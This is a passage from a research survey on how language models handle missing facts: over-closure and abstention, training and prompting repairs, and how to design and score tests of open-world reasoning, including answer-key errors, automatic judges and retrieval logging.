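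Methods such as TIAR could increase over-closure when missing facts are usually false. TIAR adds 1 − 2s to the training signal for abstaining, where s is the share of the model's answers to a question that are right. Suppose 90% of the missing facts are false and the model nearly always says "no". Then s is about 1 for the false facts and about 0 for the true ones, which makes the adjustments about −1 and +1. The average adjustment is about −0.8, so training discourages "unknown" even more than the original reward did. This would not happen if an answer counted as right only when the evidence justified it.

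CalibraRL's squared penalty could still help score a probability that the model gives alongside "unknown". If 10% of the missing facts in such cases are true, the average penalty is smallest when the model states 10%. The reward for the label would then depend on the evidence, while the reward for the probability would depend on whether the missing fact is true.

### Repairs for reasoning with "not"

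Bao and colleagues tested three ways to help models follow the well-founded reading, under which a statement caught in a loop of "not"s can be undefined. In the first, the model only translates the text into a logic program, and a solver works out the answer. In the second, the prompt tells the model to state the rule it must apply, give the value of every statement, and only then answer. The table gives accuracy on 44 programs, counting unreadable replies as wrong:

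| Model | Direct answer | States each value first | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 59% | 82% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 45% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama3-8B | 48% | 48% | 70% |

The solver helped every model, and most of the remaining errors came from faulty translations. Stating each value first helped the two larger models. Llama3-8B also improved from 49% to 62% if we exclude unreadable replies, but the number of unreadable replies rose from one to ten.

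The third repair was to fine-tune small models on worked solutions that a solver had checked. This raised Gemma-3-4B's score from 41% to 91% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 59% to 93%. The training problems described the rules as stories, and the trained Gemma model had apparently learned to handle that style of text rather than the rule itself. When Bao and colleagues put the same test problems in abstract wording, such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true", it got 28 of 44 right, compared with 30 before training.

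These repairs matter mainly for weaker models. They also address loops, not missing facts, so a model trained this way might still treat a highlights digest as complete.

### Guidance based on a model's own errors

A developer can also look for a model's common mistakes and warn against them in the prompt. Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026) automated this in *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*. A model attempts a set of practice problems five times, then a stronger model sorts its failures into categories and writes advice on the most common ones.

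One test used FOLIO, a collection of logic problems in which a conclusion can be true, false or uncertain. The first error listed in the advice for GPT-4.1-mini is "Confusing 'False' with 'Uncertain'", which is over-closure. The second is the opposite error, answering "uncertain" when the premises contradict the conclusion. With this advice, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 81.3%, compared with 79.7% for the better of two other automatic methods. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved from 75.6% to 82.5%.

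The advice fits FOLIO because all its problems use the open-world reading. It includes the line "Do NOT treat the absence of evidence as evidence of falsity." A model that followed this line when reading a complete register would treat facts missing from the register as unknown when it should treat them as false. For documents with varying coverage, the practice problems would have to include both complete and incomplete sources, so that the advice could explain when a missing fact should be treated as false. In CROWN-QA, a general instruction to be cautious helped one model and harmed another.

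The method's instructions forbid advice that encourages a model to abstain or say "not specified" when it could reasonably answer. This rule did no harm in FOLIO, where "uncertain" is one of the official answers, but it could prevent a correct "unknown" in a document assistant that treats every such answer as a refusal.

### Translating text into programs

*LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026) extends the solver approach to a wider range of problems. The system prompts a model to write an answer set program, runs it, and returns the solver's output to the model, which can accept the result or revise the program. The prompt contains a short guide to the programming language but no examples of the task.

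On MultiLogicNMR, a test of default rules and exceptions, this raised the average accuracy of five models from 59.0% to 90.5% for sceptical questions and from 52.9% to 81.0% for credulous ones. It brought no overall gain on BoardgameQA, where the text states which rule takes priority in a conflict. On that test, the four reasoning models improved from 88% to 92% on average, but DeepSeek V3 fell from 71% to about 44%.

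If the model writes a closing rule for fines when its source is only a highlights digest, the program will still run and return an unjustified "no". The solver's feedback can reveal bad syntax or a contradiction, but not that a source is partial. Errors in CROWN-QA most often began with a wrong description of coverage, so a solver alone would probably leave many of them uncorrected. Getting the closing rules from people or reliable metadata would help more.

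### Training on matched contexts

A training set could target coverage directly with matched pairs like those in CROWN-QA, where changing only the coverage changes the right answer. Suppose the passages list fines from the environment agency and none of them concerns the supplier. The examples might look like this:

| Coverage statement | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| This register lists every fine the agency has imposed since 2010. | Has the agency fined the supplier since 2010? | no |
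| This page lists selected fines the agency has imposed since 2010. | Has the agency fined the supplier since 2010? | unknown |
| This register lists every fine the agency has imposed since 2010. | Has any regulator ever fined the supplier? | unknown |

The first two rows are a matched pair, so the model can tell which answer is right only from the coverage statement. The third row keeps the statement but broadens the question, which prevents the model from learning that "every" always means "no". To keep the answers balanced, the training set would need another "no" example for each row like the third.

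The reward could follow GRACE's stages, with points first for describing the question's scope and the evidence's coverage, and then for the answer. This would give the model feedback on the step where small models most often went wrong.

The training pairs would need careful wording, because Gemma's training on stories did not carry over to abstract text. Some pairs should state outright what the source covers, and others should only name the type of source, such as a master index or a newsletter. Some should also have a complete source from which the model receives only twenty rows, since this is common in RAG.

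Strict pairs, which differ in only one statement, are harder to build from real documents. For example, a drug label's full warnings section and its Highlights differ in much more than one statement. Changing "all titles" to "selected titles" above a real list would create a strict pair, but the new heading would be false. Another option is to leave a real index of main-track papers unchanged and ask first about the main track, then about the whole conference. This trains the model to compare a question's scope with the source's, but not to recognise partial sources.

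GRACE, AWA-RL, CalibraRL, Abstain-R1 and the NAF-Bench repairs did not use pairs of contexts, real or invented, in which a coverage statement changes the answer. Matched-context training, which would use such pairs, is therefore untested. It might teach models to judge coverage, or only to recognise the phrases in the training set.

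## How should open-world reasoning be tested?

A model that judges how complete the evidence is and a model that only recognises phrases such as "complete list" can give the same answers on a simple test. To tell them apart, researchers can ask the same question several times and change only the evidence.

### One question, six contexts

Suppose the question is whether the environment agency has fined the supplier since 2010. The model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" in each of these contexts:

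| Context | What the model reads | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact stated | A notice that the agency fined the supplier in 2017 | yes |
| Fact denied | A letter from the agency stating that it has not fined the supplier since 2010 | no |
| Silent, complete | "Complete list of the agency's fines since 2010", then four fines | no |
| Silent, complete for a narrower scope | "Complete list of the agency's fines for water pollution since 2010", then the same four fines | unknown |
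| Silent, partial | "Selected fines since 2010", then the same four fines | unknown |
| Silent, coverage not stated | The same four fines with no heading | unknown |

All four fines are for water pollution, and none is against the supplier. The narrower list leaves the question open because the agency may have fined the supplier for something else.

Now consider three crude policies. They all read stated facts and denials correctly, but none of them compares the scope of the list with the scope of the question:

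| Policy when the evidence is silent | Right answers | Over-closure | Under-closure | Whole set right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unknown" | 5 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 | no |
| Always "no" | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | no |
| "No" if the word "complete" appears, otherwise "unknown" | 5 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 | no |

Two of these policies score 83%, although one never infers anything from missing information and the other does so on the basis of a single word. Whole-set scoring gives credit only when all six answers are right, so all three policies score zero. Core switch accuracy in ClosureBench gives zero to a model that ignores the stated assumption for the same reason. The separate error rates show which mistake each policy makes.

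A combined score can also hide a large error rate in a real model. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, ChatGPT Astra had the highest combined accuracy of the eight models, 54.1%, although it abstained on most of the questions whose options included the right answer. It abstained even more often when the right answer was missing, which offset those errors in the combined score.

Whole-set scores fall as the set grows, even if accuracy on each context stays the same. A model that gets each context right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all six right only 53% of the time. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 96.3% of reading-comprehension questions correctly and got 86.3% of the groups of four entirely right. Independent errors would give 86.0%, so the lower group score is not evidence of a further weakness. In CROWN-QA, by contrast,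 Qwen's paired accuracy without the rule was 42.8%, while independent errors at its two error rates would give 49%. This shortfall suggests that the model often gives the same answer to both versions.

A full test would need hundreds of such sets, with coverage worded in as many ways as in CROWN-QA. The silent contexts must also contain nothing that bears on the question. For their real documents, Min and colleagues used software to check that the exact phrase in the question appeared in none of the extracts. That works for phrases in titles, but a check for the word "fine" would miss a "penalty" against the supplier's parent company.

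### Does offering "unknown" change the answer?

The list of permitted answers can itself affect the results. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models 1,000 logic questions labelled either true or false, half from FOLIO and half from FLD, a collection of computer-generated proofs. They then added "Unknown" as a third option, which was never the right answer according to the labels:

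| Model and collection | Right without the option | Right with it | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

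Several controls helped to narrow down the cause:

- Labelling the options A, B and C changed the abstention rate by at most 6.3 percentage points.
- Moving "Unknown" to the first or second position changed it by at most 4.1 points.
- Renaming the option "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" made no significant difference.
- Replacing it with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty".
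- Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

The models chose "Unknown" selectively, for 85.1% of a separate group of questions where it was correct and 34.5% of the true-or-false questions.

Ling and colleagues also reran the questions on which the models had abstained, this time without the option to abstain. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed only when they could not work out the answer, they could work out the answers to about 32% of the questions on which they had abstained.

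The other two-thirds may reflect real difficulty, even in the case that Ling and colleagues present as their clearest evidence against genuine uncertainty. In that case, GPT-5.4-nano abstained on more FLD questions than it had previously answered correctly. But its accuracy on the rerun was 52.5%, no better than guessing, and its original 61.9% is what we would expect from a model that can work out 24% of the answers and guesses the rest. Abstaining on most questions would be reasonable for such a model. The random words don't rule this out either, because a model that can't finish a proof may choose whatever third option it is given. "Unknown" is still the wrong answer, because the premises settle the question.

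The wording of the option to abstain affects how often some models choose it. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small models that answer questions about images. In thick fog, a model with 2 billion parameters abstained on 85% of questions when the option was "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", but on 53% when it was "I don't know". Two other models responded about equally to both wordings.

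Training can make the effect extreme. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) trained small models on data that included examples of refusals. When offered an option to abstain, some of these models chose it on up to 95% of science questions, though it was never the correct answer. Without the option, they answered as accurately as before the training.

The six-context test should therefore offer the same three answers in every context. A general bias toward "unknown" would then raise under-closure and lower over-closure, but it could not make a model answer correctly for both the complete list and the partial one. Rerunning the test without "unknown" would be less useful than it was for the logic questions, because a model forced to choose between "yes" and "no" would probably answer "no" in all four silent contexts, whether or not it had interpreted their coverage correctly.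 Asking separately what each list covers would be more informative.

Researchers should also ask each question more than once. In Rath's tests, up to 27% of a model's refusals became stereotyped answers when the model ran again with different random choices. When a model must get all six answers in a set right, this much variation could change the results for many sets.

### Errors in the answer key

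A model can also lose marks because the official answer is wrong. For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers trained in logic checked FOLIO's validation set, which contains 73 stories and 202 conclusions. They corrected the labels of 17 conclusions (8.4%) and used a solver to check the new labels against corrected translations of the sentences into logic.

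Such errors lower scores more under whole-set scoring. If 8.4% of labels were wrong independently of one another, only about 59% of six-context sets would have a fully correct answer key, and a perfect model could score no higher than that. The errors may also affect the results on the "Unknown" option, since if some FOLIO conclusions labelled true or false are really uncertain, a few of the abstentions on them were correct. Mislabelling of this kind can't explain the higher abstention rates on FLD, where a computer generated both the problems and the labels.

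Some labels depend on how the reader interprets an ordinary sentence. In an example from Brunello and colleagues, a sentence states that an organisation is non-profit if it has a charitable mission, pays no profits to its owners and relies mainly on donations. A reader who takes this as a definition will conclude that an organisation without a charitable mission is not non-profit, while one who takes it as a sufficient condition will answer "unknown". The first reader has turned "if" into "if and only if", as Clark's completion does. Brunello and colleagues kept the weaker reading unless the context settled it, and marked such sentences as ambiguous. They found ambiguity in 17.8% of the 275 stories and conclusions.

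Test designers can make the same mistake they are testing for when they write wrong options for multiple-choice questions. If they choose something the source does not mention, it may still be true. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* rejects this method for that reason, and its automatic checks accept a wrong option only if the source contradicts it.

### Automatic judges and silence

Researchers often use another model to grade a model's free-text answers, and that judge may also mishandle missing facts. *LLMpedia* used GPT-4.1-nano to check claims from AI-written encyclopedia articles against Wikipedia and other sites. The paper warns that a judge without clear instructions treats "the evidence does not mention X" as "the evidence refutes X", which inflates the count of false claims.

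Under their rule, a claim counts as refuted only if the evidence contains a positive statement incompatible with it. Evidence that a school opened in 1850 refutes the claim that it opened in 1920, but evidence that the school is in Paris and teaches art is "insufficient". The prompt includes examples like these. Software also changes "refuted" to "insufficient" when the judge's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention". This changed 2.3% of the judge's "refuted" verdicts.

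Even with these precautions, "refuted" remained the least reliable verdict. A human annotator checked 33 Wikipedia-based verdicts of each kind and agreed with 93.9% of the "insufficient" ones, 87.9% of the "supported" ones and 81.8% of the "refuted" ones.

The rule suits Wikipedia, which does not claim to list every fact about a school. It would produce under-closure if applied to the complete list of fines. A judge following it would mark the claim "the agency fined the supplier in 2017" as "insufficient", although the list rules it out. If the judge answered "refuted" and explained that the complete list does not mention the supplier, the software would overturn the correct verdict. A judge that handles both kinds of source needs an exception for evidence that completely covers the claim.

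The six-context test can avoid most of this by fixing the right answers in advance, so software only has to compare labels. But Rath found that a common way to extract labels, taking the first A, B or C anywhere in a reply, would have misread up to 91% of the replies from the worst-affected models, nearly always as A. Free-text replies also need a rule for "I found no fine against the supplier", which doesn't answer the question even though it is true in all four silent contexts. It may be fairest to ask the model whether it means that there was no such fine.

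### When readers disagree about coverage

Some readers will take a page headed "Environment agency fines, 2010–2026" as a full list, while others will want a statement that nothing is missing. Labels based on how the researchers built each context, as in CROWN-QA, can't settle such a disagreement.

One option is to collect judgements from many people and keep the distribution. If 14 of 20 readers answer "unknown" and six answer "no", a test could give 0.7 points for "unknown" and 0.3 for "no". This sounds as if it rewards a model for reflecting the disagreement, but it doesn't. A model that always answers "unknown" earns 0.7 on average, while one that answers "unknown" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time earns only

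0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

To reward a model for matching the readers, the test has to require a probability and penalise its squared error. The average penalty is then smallest when the model predicts that 30% of readers will answer "no".

The distribution of human answers also measures only how people read a heading. People often take lists as exhaustive, so a majority could treat an incomplete list as complete. To test whether the pages are complete, researchers could instead compare a sample of pages that have such headings with the agency's own records. If 95% of the pages were complete, that would be good evidence about what the heading usually means. It would justify giving a probability alongside "unknown", but would not guarantee that a particular page is complete.

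It also helps to ask readers about scope and completeness separately. Two readers may both consider the list complete but disagree about the answer because only one counts a late-filing charge as a fine. Rewording the question would resolve that disagreement.

Whole-set scoring should use only contexts with a clear right answer, and disputed headings should have a separate score. Omitting disputed headings would make the test easier than real work, where they are common. Brunello and colleagues show the value of reporting both. Gemma 4 31B correctly translated 74.2% of all the corrected FOLIO entries into logic, but 82.7% of the unambiguous ones, so part of its apparent error rate came from sentences with more than one defensible translation.

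### What changes with real retrieval

In a fixed-context test, the researchers know exactly what the model read, so the saved prompt and the answer are enough to score it. With real retrieval, the evidence depends on the search, and the right answer can differ between the passages and the collection they came from. Suppose the supplier is not in the agency's complete register:

| What happened | Justified by the passages | Justified by the collection |
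|---|---|---|
| The search returned the whole register, with its heading | no | no |
| The search returned 20 rows of the register | unknown | no |
| The search timed out and returned nothing | unknown | no |
| The collection does not include the register | unknown | unknown |

If the model receives 20 rows and answers "unknown", its answer is correct given that evidence, and the search is at fault. Answering "no" would match the collection but wrongly treat the 20 rows as complete. A test that compares answers only with the collection would therefore mark the better-supported answer wrong.

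To tell these cases apart, the test must record:

- the version of the collection and the date of the search
- every query, including those that failed
- the results, in order, and the text that reached the model after any trimming
- the documents that the user had permission to see
- the places that the agent needed to check, as in GroundEval

Dates and permissions can change the right answer. Flynt gives the example of an agent that uses a document from 12 March to answer a question about what someone could have known on 5 March. The document may be accurate, but it was not available on 5 March.

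A fixed collection of documents makes the test repeatable. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces live web search with a set of human-checked documents, so researchers can combine different search engines and models and see which of the two is limiting the results. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) points out that on the live web, an outside system controls the documents, their ranking and the extracts shown, and all of these can change. For questions about missing facts, a page published between two runs could change the right answer from "unknown" to "yes". Without a saved copy of the search results, researchers could not tell whether the model or the web had changed.
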